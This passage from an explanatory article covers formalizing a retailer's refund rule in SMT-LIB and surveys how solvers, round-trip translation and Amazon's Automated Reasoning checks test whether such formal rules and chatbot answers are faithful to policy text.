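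In mathematics, the model usually has to prove a given statement, but here it writes the rules itself, and the kernel can certify the consequences of a wrong rule. Heydari and Leowald call this the specification gap and rely on the tests to narrow it. With "promptly", the tests could make the gap worse. Drafts that set the limit at 24 hours and at 72 hours would both get full marks on the clear cases, while a draft that leaves promptness for a person to judge might fail because it returns no verdict. The model would then learn to pick a number. If the commentary discussed a 30-hour delay, the model would learn the commentator's reading.

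One remedy is to include tests whose correct answer is "undecided". A draft that sets a fixed limit would then fail on the 30-hour report. Heydari and Leowald have not yet compared their system with others, so nobody knows how well such training would work.

The retailer can apply the same idea without training a model. It can clear reports filed within 24 hours, flag those filed after 72 hours, and send the rest to a manager with the authority to interpret the term. If managers record their reasons, the retailer can later narrow the 24-to-72-hour range where their decisions agree, and leave it unchanged where the decisions depend on how busy the shop was.

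## Testing whether the formal version is faithful

The retailer has to check whether the formal version of its refund rule gives the right verdicts. The checks range from running a parser to asking a lawyer, and each misses some errors. The table lists them roughly in order of how much evidence a pass provides.

| Check | What a pass shows | An error it can miss in the refund rule |
|---|---|---|
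| Syntax | The solver can read the formulas | Any error of meaning |
| Consistency | At least one case satisfies all the formulas | A ban on every refund, whatever the amount |
| Match with a gold standard | The draft agrees with one expert version | A mistake that the expert also made |
| Test cases | The verdicts are right in those cases | "At least 500" for "above 500", if no case involves exactly 500 euros |
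| Equivalence of independent translations | Two drafts give the same verdict in every case | A mistake in both drafts |
| Translation back into words | The description of the formula matches the text | A missing detail that the comparison overlooks |
| Expert review | Someone who knows the law accepts the reading | An unusual case that the expert didn't think of |

### How often trained coders agree

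Researchers usually score a model's translation against a gold standard, which assumes that another expert would have written much the same rules. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Encoding legislation*. Three legally trained research assistants encoded parts of Australia's Copyright Act in defeasible deontic logic. They had worked together on an earlier encoding project and followed its naming conventions. In the first week, each worked alone on four exceptions to copyright, such as fair dealing for research or study. In the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on a list of atoms, then separately encoded three other sections.

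The similarity of two coders is the number of atoms (or rules) they share, divided by the average number they wrote. The table gives the range over the three pairs of coders, with the mean in brackets.

| | Atoms, week 1 | Rules, week 1 | Atoms, week 2 | Rules, week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 0–12% (4%) | 0% | 52–63% (58%) | 0–3% (1%) |
| After cleaning up | 30–56% (40%) | 11–29% (17%) | 81–88% (85%) | 27–53% (39%) |

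The clean-up standardized capitals, tenses and filler words such as "the", and repaired rules that wouldn't run. It mainly changed form, so even the second row doesn't measure agreement in meaning. The two weeks also covered different sections, so part of the improvement may come from the text rather than from the shared list.

Some of the differences were harmless. For "research or study", one coder wrote a single atom and another wrote eight, separating lecturing from teaching and study from research. Other differences matter more than they seem to. One section gives the owner of a literary work "other than a computer program" an exclusive right over commercial rental. One coder made "not a computer program" a condition of the right, while another applied the right to all literary works and added a higher-ranking exception for computer programs. Witt and colleagues call both versions technically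 sound, but this logic requires a negated condition to be proved. If the facts don't mention whether the work is a computer program, the owner therefore has the right under the second version but not the first.

A follow-up, *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025), did match atoms and rules by meaning. Two groups of four law students in Dhaka learned a fixed procedure for building atoms out of subjects, predicates and objects, then encoded much the same sections. When the groups worked independently, 58% of their atoms and 38% of their rules had the same meaning. On the sections that the research team monitored, both figures were above 97%. The team may have passed its own reading on to both groups, in which case the high agreement doesn't show that the reading was right.

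Both experiments were small, but they affect how to interpret the models' scores. The best models in the study by Horner and colleagues fully matched 69% of the expert rules. That study used a different text and a different way of counting, but 69% may be about as close as a second expert would have come. A model can therefore score low against a gold standard because it chose another defensible encoding, or high because it learned one team's habits.

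### Errors that a solver accepts

A parser detects missing brackets and a solver detects contradictory rules, but neither detects a reversed comparison. If a draft forbids unapproved refunds *below* 500 euros, the solver returns "sat", as it does for the correct rule, because each rule can be satisfied. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) study drafts that run without error and produce the same verdict as a correct version but differ in meaning. They prove the obvious but important point that no score based only on the verdict can distinguish such a draft from the correct version.

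Test cases work better because someone has worked out the verdict for each one by hand. But the five cases that exposed the four wrong versions of the refund rule involve only refunds of 20 and 800 euros, so a version that wrongly says "at least 500" passes all five.

A tester can find gaps like this by deliberately adding small errors to the formal version, such as a reversed comparison, a changed number or a missing condition, and checking whether any test case fails. If every case still passes after ">" is changed to ">=", the retailer needs a sixth case with a refund of exactly 500 euros.

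### Comparing two versions in every case

A solver can find the sixth case itself if it has two versions to compare. Suppose two people, or two different models, translate the ban independently:

```
(declare-const amount Real)
(declare-const issued Bool)
(declare-const approved Bool)
(define-fun breach_a () Bool
  (and issued (> amount 500.0) (not approved)))
(define-fun breach_b () Bool
  (and issued (>= amount 500.0) (not approved)))
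(assert (distinct breach_a breach_b))
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

The `assert` line asks for a case in which one version reports a breach and the other doesn't. "Unsat" would mean that no such case exists and that the versions are equivalent. Here the answer is "sat", and the only possible counterexample is

issued = true, approved = false, amount = 500

because "above 500" and "at least 500" differ at no other amount. The solver can't tell which version is wrong. Somebody has to look at the rule, but only to answer one question: may a clerk refund exactly 500 euros without approval? The rule says "above 500", so the clerk may, and version B is wrong.

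The solver checks each direction separately and finds no case that is a breach only under version A. Version B is therefore stricter and would classify clerks who followed the rule as breaking it.

The comparison works only if both versions use the same atoms. The coder who used one atom for "research or study" and the coder who used eight would first need a rule linking their atoms. Amounts also need to be in whole cents. Otherwise, the solver can return 500.005 euros as a counterexample to a version that bans unapproved refunds from 500.01 euros upwards, even though that version is right in practice. The consistency check has to come before the comparison, because any two sets of formulas that each contradict themselves count as equivalent.

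Agreement between translations is better evidence that they are faithful when the translators have less in common. Amazon's framework relies on several translations of the same text, but even two different models may make the same mistake where the wording is easy to misread, for example by both turning "the same day" into "within 24 hours".

### Translating the formula back into words

A retailer with only one draft can generate a second one from it. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett do this in three stages. A model translates the rule into SMT-LIB. The model then describes the formula in English, in a fresh call that doesn't include the original text. A third call translates the description back into SMT-LIB, and Z3 checks whether the first and last formulas are equivalent. Every stage uses the same supplied vocabulary, so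 the atoms match.

If the formulas differ, a model examines the two texts and two formulas and identifies the first stage that changed the meaning. The system redoes that stage with an explanation of the fault, reruns the later stages and compares again, up to three times. Amrollahi and colleagues compared this targeted repair with redoing a random stage and with starting over, using 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas. The table gives the percentage of rules whose two formulas were equivalent at the end.

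| Rules and translating model | No repair | Random stage | Starting over | Targeted repair | Targeted repair, Claude finds the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7 | 66.7 | 64.7 | 85.3 | (same) |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61.3 | 78.7 | 84.7 | 82.7 | 90.7 |
| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3 | 77.9 | 81.8 | 85.7 | (same) |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 67.1 | 77.6 | 85.5 | 78.9 | 94.7 |

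Targeted repair depends on finding the faulty stage. GPT-5.2 traced the fault to the first stage in 83% of its diagnoses of traffic rules and 97% of those of wildlife rules, which meant redoing almost everything each time. This was largely due to the prompt, which included an instruction to check the stages in order and stop at the first fault. Without that instruction, the rates fell to 9% and 16%. In two repeat runs, Claude's targeted repair did no better on the wildlife rules than starting over, though it used fewer calls.

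These percentages do not measure how many rules the system translated correctly, because a rule can pass after a repair that leaves its first formula, the one a company would use, unchanged. Claude attributed 55% of the faults in traffic rules and 60% of those in wildlife rules to the third stage, and repairing that stage changes only the last formula.

The team tested whether rules that passed the solver's check were also more faithful by having a small language model compare each original rule with its English description. They counted a rule as having drifted if the model found the two texts unrelated or contradictory. After targeted repair, drift was 1.4 to 2.5 times as common among rules that failed the check as among those that passed. For GPT-5.2's traffic rules, 35% of the failing rules had drifted, compared with 14% of the passing ones. But the failing groups contained only 11 to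 26 rules each, and across all the repair methods about 16% of the passing rules had also drifted.

One of the researchers also judged 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing which had passed. Thirteen of the 14 that had passed were faithful, as were eight of the 11 that had failed, so failures in this small sample were usually false alarms. The other four formulas had only minor faults.

A pass can also mislead. Suppose the first stage turns the refund rule into "amount ≥ 500". The second stage accurately describes this as "refunds of 500 euros or more need approval", and the third accurately translates that description back into "amount ≥ 500". The formulas are equivalent, so the rule passes. The third stage has no access to the original text, so it can't detect the error. The round trip exposes a first-stage mistake only if a later stage fails to reproduce it. If the second and third stages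 were flawless, every rule would pass. This check may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors as models get better at describing formulas. Independent drafts don't have this weakness, because both translators work from the rule itself.

### Comparing the formula with the original text

Several checks from 2026 compare the formula with the original text more directly. Singh and colleagues trained a reward model, which scores another model's output. To label the training data, they used Z3 to check in both directions whether thousands of candidate formulas were equivalent to reference formulas. They also added wrong formulas made by small edits, keeping only those that still ran and gave the expected verdict. Once trained, the reward model receives only the text and a candidate formula, and its score is the probability it assigns to "yes, this is correct".

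On 950 candidates written by other models, the score reached an AUROC of 0.961. This is the chance that a randomly chosen correct formula gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC was 0.955 after the team removed candidates whose source texts had also appeared in training. On another set of 488 candidates, the method reached 0.950, compared with 0.578 for a round trip through English. On other collections of logic problems, the score's AUROC ranged from 0.642 to 0.964.

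The reward model learns to predict agreement with a reference formula, so it has the same weakness as gold standards. Singh and colleagues asked a panel of language models whether each formula in a set of disputed candidates captured what the text meant. An untrained model acting as judge predicted the panel's majority view better than the reward model did, at 0.778 against 0.679. The reward model was better at predicting equivalence with the reference, at 0.907 against 0.654. A company whose policy has an approved reading could train such a model on it, but the score is much less useful for deciding which reading to approve.

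Clause coverage is a check that needs no training. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, use it in Monty, a tool that translates statements about what a piece of Java code should do. A model describes the candidate formula in English, and a second call scores how well the clauses of the description match those of the original statement, in both directions. One of their examples, which resembles the 500-euro limit, is a statement about inserting an element into a list at a valid position, including the position just after the last element. A candidate that required the position to be "less than the size" of the list missed that case and scored 0.525, below the threshold of 0.6.

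Another candidate got a perfect score although it crashed when the inserted element was empty. Monty therefore also runs each candidate against the code. If one plausible candidate passes these tests and another fails, Monty shows the programmer a case on which they differ and asks which result is right. With a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, the share of returned translations that were correct rose from 75% to 92% on one data set and from 64% to 85% on another. A program that had the correct answers took the programmer's place, so real users might help less. The retailer could still use this method, since a manager who can't read formulas can say whether an unapproved refund of exactly 500 euros breaks the rule.

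Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, use no language model to judge whether a translation is faithful. Their program parses the sentence with a hand-built grammar of English and derives the readings it allows. "Every student read a book" has two readings: all the students read the same book, or they may have read different ones. Z3 then compares the candidate translation with each reading. The program certifies the candidate if it is equivalent to at least one reading, and rejects it only if the search was complete and none of the readings it could convert matched. Otherwise it abstains.

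To compare checks, Clark and Katz copied correct formulas and put one deliberate error in each copy. The table shows the percentage of correct formulas each check accepted and the percentage of wrong formulas it rejected, for simple sentences from the ProofWriter data set and for longer ones the team wrote.

| Check | Simple: correct accepted | Simple: wrong rejected | Long: correct accepted | Long: wrong rejected |
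|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOL-Proof | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A model's direct judgment | 80.1 | 97.8 | 98.8 | 49.9 |
| Clause coverage | 53.0 | 86.3 | 59.1 | 68.4 |
| Round trip with a solver | 90.3 | 22.0 | 0.9 | 98.8 |

The round-trip check accepted 78% of the wrong formulas for simple sentences, as one would expect when a model can describe a formula accurately and translate the description back. On long sentences, the models reproduced almost no formulas, right or wrong. All the checks except FOL-Proof ran on small models with about 4 to 7 billion parameters, and current large models would surely do better. The ProofWriter figures also overstate how well FOL-Proof performs, because they start from formulas already certified as correct. On that data set as a whole, FOL-Proof certified 78% of the correct translations and abstained on the rest.

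Abstaining leaves many questions unanswered when each one depends on many sentences. Clark and Katz let a reasoning program answer only if FOL-Proof had certified every premise and the question itself. Every answer the program gave was right, but it answered only 25.5% of the ProofWriter questions, and 57% and 70% of those in two other data sets.

FOL-Proof's few false acceptances came from readings that the grammar allows but people rarely intend. It certified translations of "some A is not B" that meant "no A is B". In a policy, it could similarly accept "no refund needs approval" as a translation of "some refunds do not need approval". The program can't yet check the refund rule, because its logic has neither arithmetic nor deontic operators. If extended, the method would suit policies well, because it could show which of two readings a formula uses, and a lawyer could then confirm that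 the reading is the intended one.

### Helping people review the result

Somebody still has to decide whether the verdicts are the right ones, and few managers can read SMT-LIB. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, worked on the same problem for access policies, which determine who may open which files in cloud storage. Their tool, PolicySummarizer, computes a text pattern that covers exactly the files a policy makes accessible. For one short policy about songs and lyrics, the pattern had more than 4,000 characters. A language model therefore shortens it, and a program counts the file names that each pattern covers, up to a maximum length:

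similarity = names covered by both patterns / names covered by at least one

If the similarity is below a threshold that the user has set, the tool shows the exact pattern instead of the short one.

For rules with limits, the similarity threshold needs to be 1. Among unapproved refunds from one cent to 1,000 euros, "above 500" makes 50,000 amounts a breach and "at least 500" makes 50,001, so their similarity is 0.99998. They differ only at exactly 500 euros, a round sum that a shop may well refund every week. Vatsa and colleagues also recommend a threshold of 1 when the stakes are high.

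In the user study, 41 people, mostly software engineers and graduate students, reviewed policies first as raw code and then with the tool. The table shows how many answered correctly.

| Task | Raw code | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| List everything the policy makes accessible | 25 | 41 |
| Name one accessible file outside the intended folder | 29 | 35 |
| List what a revised policy newly allows | 18 | 39 |
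| List what a revised policy no longer allows | 16 | 38 |

On the last and hardest task, accuracy rose from 39% to 93%. The revised policy reworded the old one without changing its effect, so the right answer to both questions about it was "nothing". Many participants who had only the code mistook the change of wording for a change of meaning. A retailer that reorganizes its rules would face the same risk.

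Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so practice explains some of the improvement. Vatsa and colleagues estimate that practice alone would have brought the hardest task to about 28 correct answers out of 41, well short of the 38 observed. The summaries in the study were accurate, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice a wrong one.

A summary written by a model without such a check would be riskier. In another test, models explained 587 access policies in English, then rebuilt each policy from the explanation. For every reasoning model, explanations of the original and rebuilt policies were at least 90% similar on average. Yet only 36% of the rebuilt policies were equivalent to the originals for the worst model, and 94% for the best. A reviewer comparing only the explanations would have missed many differences.

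Even an accurate summary describes only what the formal version does, not whether it is lawful. Witt and colleagues cite "robodebt", an Australian system that raised hundreds of thousands of false welfare debts because of legal errors in its rules. The class action settlement was worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars. Witt and colleagues recommend a separate legal review, in which reviewers read each provision in light of its context and purpose and, where it is unclear, consult court decisions and definitions elsewhere in the statute. Reviewers can also work through a fixed list of questions, such as the six that Horner and colleagues used.

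Witt and colleagues warn that restructuring a rule to fit the programming language can accidentally change its meaning. If a programmer restructures the refund rule after the lawyer has read it, a solver should compare the two versions. The lawyer should review any counterexample before anyone uses the new version to decide a case.

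## Checking statements and conduct against formalized rules

Once the retailer has tested its formal version of the refund rule, it can check whether clerks followed the rule and whether a chatbot describes it correctly. Both checks need the formal rules, the facts of the case in the rules' vocabulary, a solver's result, and an explanation that a person can follow.

### Translating the facts

Suppose the refund log contains the entry "800 € to customer, Dana said ok". Before a solver can use it, a person or a model has to turn it into values for the atoms. The amount is 800, the clerk issued the refund, and `approved` is true if Dana is a manager. If the model wrongly treats Dana as a manager, the solver will find no violation by the clerk. This is a second translation, and it can fail even if the rules were translated perfectly. *CPUNeSy* (2026) adds that a model writing a solver's input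 may introduce facts that the source doesn't support.

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* shows how often this step fails. In one setup, people had already translated the tax statutes into Prolog, and the model translated only the facts of each case, with five similar solved cases as examples. GPT-5 got 86 of 100 cases right and 9 wrong, and its program gave no result for the other 5. Correct rules and good examples helped a great deal. When GPT-5 had to write the rules as well, without examples, it got 53 right and 13 wrong.

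Running the translation twice and accepting only matching results reduced GPT-5's wrong answers from 9 to 6 but doubled the unanswered cases from 5 to 10. The study also estimated the average cost per case, counting overpaid tax as the amount overpaid, a large underpayment as a 20% penalty, and an unanswered case as $270, the average cost of filing a tax return. The second run raised GPT-5's average cost from $15.78 to $29.28 but lowered GPT-4.1's from $247.99 to $40.08, mainly by removing very expensive errors.

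Facts are easier to translate into logic when the language model answers small questions about them. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) describes a system from Fujitsu that checks non-disclosure agreements against a company's negotiating rules. One rule flags an agreement that protects spoken information but allows more than ten days to confirm it in writing. The model answers questions such as "is the deadline ten days or less?", and Z3, rather than the model, applies the rule to determine whether the agreement complies.

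On 475 decisions that the company's legal team had verified, the system was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 75.8% for GPT-4.1 answering directly. Always answering "compliant" would have scored 86.5%. The share of flags that were correct ranged from 48% to 84% across the five contracts. GPT-4.1 reached 84.4% without a solver when its prompt also included the rewritten rules, so about half of the gain over direct answers came from clearer wording. Over ten runs, 97% of the decisions stayed the same. Z3 always gives the same verdict on the same facts, so the variation came from reading the contracts.

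A model can also give each fact a probability. *PL-Guard* (2026) does this for hand-written chatbot safety rules. Compared with having a model judge compliance directly, this reduced unsafe answers from 6.0% to 0.5% but raised wrongful refusals from 5.2% to 14.4%. A retailer could use probabilities to send doubtful approvals like Dana's to a person.

### How Amazon's service builds a policy model

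Automated Reasoning checks is a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's policy. It is the best-documented commercial system of this kind. AWS made it generally available in August 2025, and its researchers described it that November, as ARc, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*.

The first part of ARc turns the policy document into a policy model made up of variables, each described in ordinary English, and rules in SMT-LIB. ARc splits the document into pieces, has a language model formalize each one, and returns faulty code to the language model for repair. It then merges variables with similar descriptions to address the problem of one thing having several names, though this could also merge two things that the policy treats differently. ARc produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules from a 274-page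 document.

The rules can contain numbers, true-or-false values and fixed lists of options, but not deontic operators or "for all", so a permission to refund becomes a variable such as `refundAllowed`. Each check covers one situation, so it misses a large refund split into small ones unless the policy model has a variable for the total.

People can then optionally vet the policy model. A program warns them about unused variables and contradictory rules. They can read the rules in SMT-LIB or in "if … then" sentences that a program fills in from templates, so that no language model can distort them. They can also write test questions with expected verdicts, or have the solver generate test cases. If a generated case has the wrong verdict, the fault must be in the policy model, because no language model translated the case. If a handwritten test fails, the error could be in the translation of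 either the policy or the question.

### How it checks an answer

The second part of ARc translates a question and its answer into premises and a conclusion. For example, "A manager approved it, so you can issue the 800-euro refund" becomes the premises `amount = 800` and `approved` and the conclusion `refundAllowed`. Three language models translate the text separately, and a solver compares the results. The confidence score is the share of translations that support the claim. All three must agree by default, though AWS lets customers change the threshold.

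The solver then searches for a counterexample to the claim, and the claim is valid if the policy model allows none. The table lists the possible verdicts in the order ARc checks for them.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example for the refund rule |
|---|---|---|
| TooComplex | The text or its translation is too long | An answer that covers hundreds of refunds |
| TranslationAmbiguous | The translations disagree too much | "You can issue it if she agrees" |
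| NoTranslations | The policy model has no variables for the text | "The shop opens at nine" |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the policy model | An approved gift-card refund, if one rule allows it and another forbids it |
| Invalid | The conclusion contradicts the rules and premises | "You can issue 800 euros without approval" |
| Valid | The conclusion follows | "You can't issue 800 euros, because no manager approved it" |
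| Satisfiable | The conclusion may be true or false | "You can issue this 800-euro refund" |

The order of the checks matters because anything follows from a contradiction. Without the earlier check for Impossible, both "you can" and "you can't" would count as Valid. For Impossible, Invalid and Valid, ARc returns the rules behind the verdict. For Satisfiable, it returns one scenario in which the answer is right and one in which it is wrong. In this example, the scenarios would differ in whether a manager had approved the refund.

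A "Valid" verdict covers only what the variables capture. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says they can hand in homework late "because I have a fake doctor's note". If no variable records whether a note is fake, the statement can pass. A forged approval could pass the refund check the same way. The service only reports its findings, so the retailer's software must decide whether to withhold an answer. AWS says automated reasoning is unsuitable for subjective decisions, which would include whether a clerk reported "promptly".

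### The park-admission example

The ARc paper illustrates the method with the pricing rules of an invented park. Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off, and any discount carries a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the admission with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of value and come in units of five. Anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

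A senior with 35.40 dollars asks whether that is enough in the low season, and a chatbot answers no. The obvious calculation supports the chatbot:

| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season admission | 37.50 | 37.50 |
| After the discount | 22.50 | 28.125 |
| With the processing fee | 32.50 | 38.125 |
| Paid before tax | 32.50 | 23.125 in cash + 9.00 for credits = 32.125 |
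| Paid with tax | 35.75 | 35.34 |

If the senior buys 15 credits, they can get in with six cents left over. The chatbot's answer is therefore wrong in that case but right if the senior doesn't use credits, so ARc returns "Satisfiable". Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both labeled the answer valid. Both ruled out credits because credits reduce the discount, without calculating the price.

The verdict on the chatbot's answer depends on the policy model. The calculation taxes the 32.125 dollars that the visitor spends. If the park taxed the full fee of 38.125 dollars, the visitor would pay 35.94 dollars and the chatbot would be right. "Final expense" suggests the first reading, but a solver can't confirm it.

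### The test of 1,689 decisions

The ARc team tested the service on questions about 59 policy documents. They started with human-written answers and made wrong ones by removing conditions, reversing answers or merging contradictory ones. This produced 377 valid question-answer pairs and 186 that were not valid, including 14 questions that the documents don't answer. ARc checked each of the 563 pairs three times, using policy models that nobody had vetted, for a total of 1,689 decisions.

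The headline result is a soundness of 99.4%. In logic, a method is sound if it never proves anything false, but here the word has another meaning:

soundness = 1 − wrong approvals / all decisions = 1 − 10 / 1,689

A system scores 100% if it approves nothing and still scores 67% if it approves everything, because only a third of the pairs are wrong. ARc approved 179 answers, of which 10, or about one in 18, were wrong. It approved only 169 of the 1,131 valid answers, a recall of 14.9%.

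The table compares ARc with some of the other methods tested. In the "judge" rows, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or a group of three model calls reads the policy and answers directly. LINC is an earlier system that translates text into first-order logic, and SelfCheckGPT compares an answer with other answers that a model generates.

| Method | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Soundness | Recall | Share of approvals that are wrong |
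|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, all three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 14.9% | 5.6% |
| ARc, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| ARc, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 28.0% | 7.8% |
| Judge, three votes agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 32.4% | 7.6% |
| Judge, Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 55.0% | 7.3% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 6.6% | 1.3% |
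| SelfCheckGPT | 976 | 118 | 93.0% | 86.3% | 10.8% |

Using three translations instead of one prevented 17 wrong approvals but also 148 correct ones. The share of wrong approvals fell by about two percentage points. Most of the rise in soundness therefore came from approving fewer answers.

Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking approved more than three times as many valid answers as ARc, and 7.3% of its approvals were wrong, compared with 5.6% of ARc's. The difference in error rates could be due to chance, especially since ARc's ten wrong approvals may come from as few as four pairs. ARc adds an explanation that others can check, because each approval comes with the formulas and rules behind it.

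The team chose soundness because its customers, whose chatbots handle thousands of requests a day, want to know how likely any one request is to get a wrong approval. That is a reasonable question for an operator, but someone reading an approved answer needs to know how often approvals are wrong, which depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If only 5% of a chatbot's answers were wrong and ARc treated its answers as it did those in the test, about one approval in 160 would be wrong. The test can't confirm this because its errors are artificial, and the team acknowledges that real chatbots may make different ones.

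### The defence of low recall

The team defends the low recall by arguing that a wrong approval, such as telling a customer they qualify for a 0% interest loan, does harm at scale, while a withheld approval only causes a delay. The chatbot can revise its answer using ARc's feedback, or pass the question to a person.

On vetted policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers that ARc classified as valid from 9% to 46%. A chatbot can often fix a "Satisfiable" answer by adding the missing condition, for example "if a manager has approved it". Answers first classified as "Impossible" never became valid, which makes sense if the fault is in the rules.

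These figures come from ARc's own verdicts, so they don't show that the revised answers were right. The 14 unanswerable questions provide a small independent check. After up to ten rounds of revision on the test data, ARc approved an answer to one of them, the three-vote judge approved nine, and three more lenient methods approved all 14. This supports the team's claim that ARc resists answers that merely sound better. But even at 46%, more than half of the answers would need a person or go out unapproved, and each check takes 5 to 15 seconds.

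AWS's marketing claims more than these results support. In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI systems* (2026), Cook, an Amazon scientist and co-author of the ARc paper, says that the service can "verify accuracy by up to 99%". In the paper's test, ARc's accuracy in the usual sense, the share of decisions that are correct, was 42.4%. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow the rules. Such a guarantee covers the solver's step, but not the two translations before it.

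### Vetting Ryanair's refund policy

The ARc team also measured the effect of vetting, using the airline Ryanair's refund policy. They wrote 62 test items, 44 of them valid, and checked them against the policy model before and after people revised it.

| | Valid items approved | Invalid items approved | Soundness | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before vetting | 11 of 44 | 2 of 18 | 96.8% | 25.0% |
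| After vetting | 20 of 44 | 0 of 18 | 100% | 45.5% |

Vetting took several person-hours. The improvement in recall is large, but the 100% figure is weak evidence, since a true error rate of up to about 15% could produce no errors in 18 items. Only about a third of the items were entirely new, because the team had used some of the others during vetting.

One error concerned passengers whom the airline had refused to let on board. The policy begins with a general statement that nobody gets a refund if the flight operated and they didn't travel, and lists exceptions much later. ARc had formalized the two passages separately. With shortened names, the rules were:

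```
(=> (and operated (not travelled)) (not refund))
(=> denied_boarding refund)
```

A passenger denied boarding on a flight that operated meets both conditions, so the first rule refuses the refund and the second grants it. When a test answer correctly said that such a passenger gets a refund, ARc returned "Impossible" and named both rules. The repair is to add the exception to the first rule:

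```
(=> (and operated (not travelled) (not denied_boarding))
    (not refund))
```

The policy has several such exceptions, and each has to go into the first rule, which defeasible deontic logic would avoid.

Other problems needed a decision about what the policy meant. It says that passengers may be entitled to a refund after a delay of at least five hours, but doesn't specify whether this includes those who took the delayed flight. It also doesn't specify what happens if a death occurs on the day of travel instead of before it. Only a reviewer at the airline could answer these questions without guessing.

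### Trials in finance

In *VERAFI*, Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2026) used Amazon's service to write more than 80 rules for questions about company accounts. One rule defines return on assets as net income divided by average total assets. An agent with a calculator and web search answered correctly 90.4% of the time without the rules and 94.7% with them.

No solver checks the answers, although the system's full name includes the word "verified". The rules only go into the agent's prompt, and the printed procedure inserts just their plain-English versions. The experiment therefore shows at most that a list of accounting definitions helps a model. It covers four companies, and another model judged the answers. The paper doesn't state the number of questions, but the hit rates in its retrieval test are all multiples of 1/21. If there were 21 questions, the gain from the rules is about one question.

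### Trials in tax and public benefits

Tax law suits this kind of check because the right answer is usually a number. In *Law And Order* (2026), a model turns US tax forms and instructions into a program, then repairs it using test cases from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program. The final test uses 51 tax returns from a separate collection. Repairing rules against an existing calculator works only where someone has already encoded the law, though it could help with yearly updates.

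Rules for public benefits are harder to encode. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, a Georgetown University report from March 2025, describes experiments with the rules for food assistance (SNAP) and Medicaid, which provides health cover for people with low incomes. The source texts are themselves hard to work with. California's SNAP manual has 1,395 pages, and the state's Medicaid plan includes scanned pages that have some revoked rules crossed out by pen.

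The Georgetown team had GPT-4o fill in a template of SNAP rules for three states. Without source documents, it got every income and asset limit wrong. When given excerpts from the official manuals, it filled in everything correctly except a few items, such as Georgia's certification period, for which the team's database lacked the necessary text.

Results were worse when the task was to write a whole program that determines whether a SNAP applicant in Georgia has to register for work. A short prompt and a three-step process both produced incorrect programs, and a detailed prompt produced one that was partly correct. In the three-step process, GPT-4o summarized the policy, outlined the program and then wrote the code. The outline exempted every carer, although the policy exempts only those who look after a child under six or someone incapacitated, and the final program didn't run. Newer models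 would probably do better, but the team would still lack test cases written by policy experts.

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, check whether the letters that tell people why they lost a benefit fit the program's rules. They used OpenAI's o1 to formalize the rules of CalFresh, California's version of SNAP, and the explanations from 50 contested cases. In one case, the county ended a person's benefits because their monthly income of $2,678.41 was over the $2,082 limit. This explanation fitted the rules, so the solver returned "sat". "Unsat" would mean that the explanation did not fit the rules, but the decision might still be right for another reason.

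The system was right in 97.7% of the checks. However, the team made the faulty letters by reversing the outcome, so that a letter cited excessive income as the reason for *granting* benefits. Any caseworker could notice this error without a solver. The system's scores for identifying the rules involved in such a conflict ranged from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship, where 1 is perfect.

"Sat" is also a weak standard for a justification, because it shows only that the letter doesn't contradict the rules. It corresponds to ARc's "Satisfiable", not its "Valid". A letter that ended someone's benefits because they own a bicycle could pass, as long as no rule entitled that person to benefits. Testing whether the outcome follows from the rules and the stated facts would catch this kind of error. The hearing records also include how each appeal ended, so a later study could test the system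 on letters from cases that the county lost.

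## Checking an agent's plan before it acts

If an AI agent handles the retailer's refunds, the retailer can look for breaches before any money is paid out. Many agents write out a plan before they make a tool call (a single action, such as issuing a refund through the payment system), and a program can check that plan before the agent acts. Checking a plan differs from judging a finished case because a plan with branches can unfold in several ways, and each has to comply.

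### Turning a plan into states

Suppose the agent has to deal with a complaint about an 800-euro order and writes this plan:

```
order = look_up(order_id)
if order.regular_customer:
    issue_refund(order, 800)
else:
    answer = ask_manager(order)
    if answer == "yes":
        issue_refund(order, 800)
    else:
        decline(order)
```

A model checker needs the plan as a state model, which logicians call a Kripke structure. It consists of states, at least one of them a starting state, transitions between states, and labels that list the atoms true in each state. Each point in the plan becomes a state. Each tool call becomes a transition to the next state, where the labels show which atoms are true after the call. A branch becomes a choice between two transitions, and a loop becomes a choice between another round and the exit.

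| State | What has just happened | True atoms | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | Nothing yet | None | s1 |
| s1 | The agent looked up the order | None | s2 or s3 |
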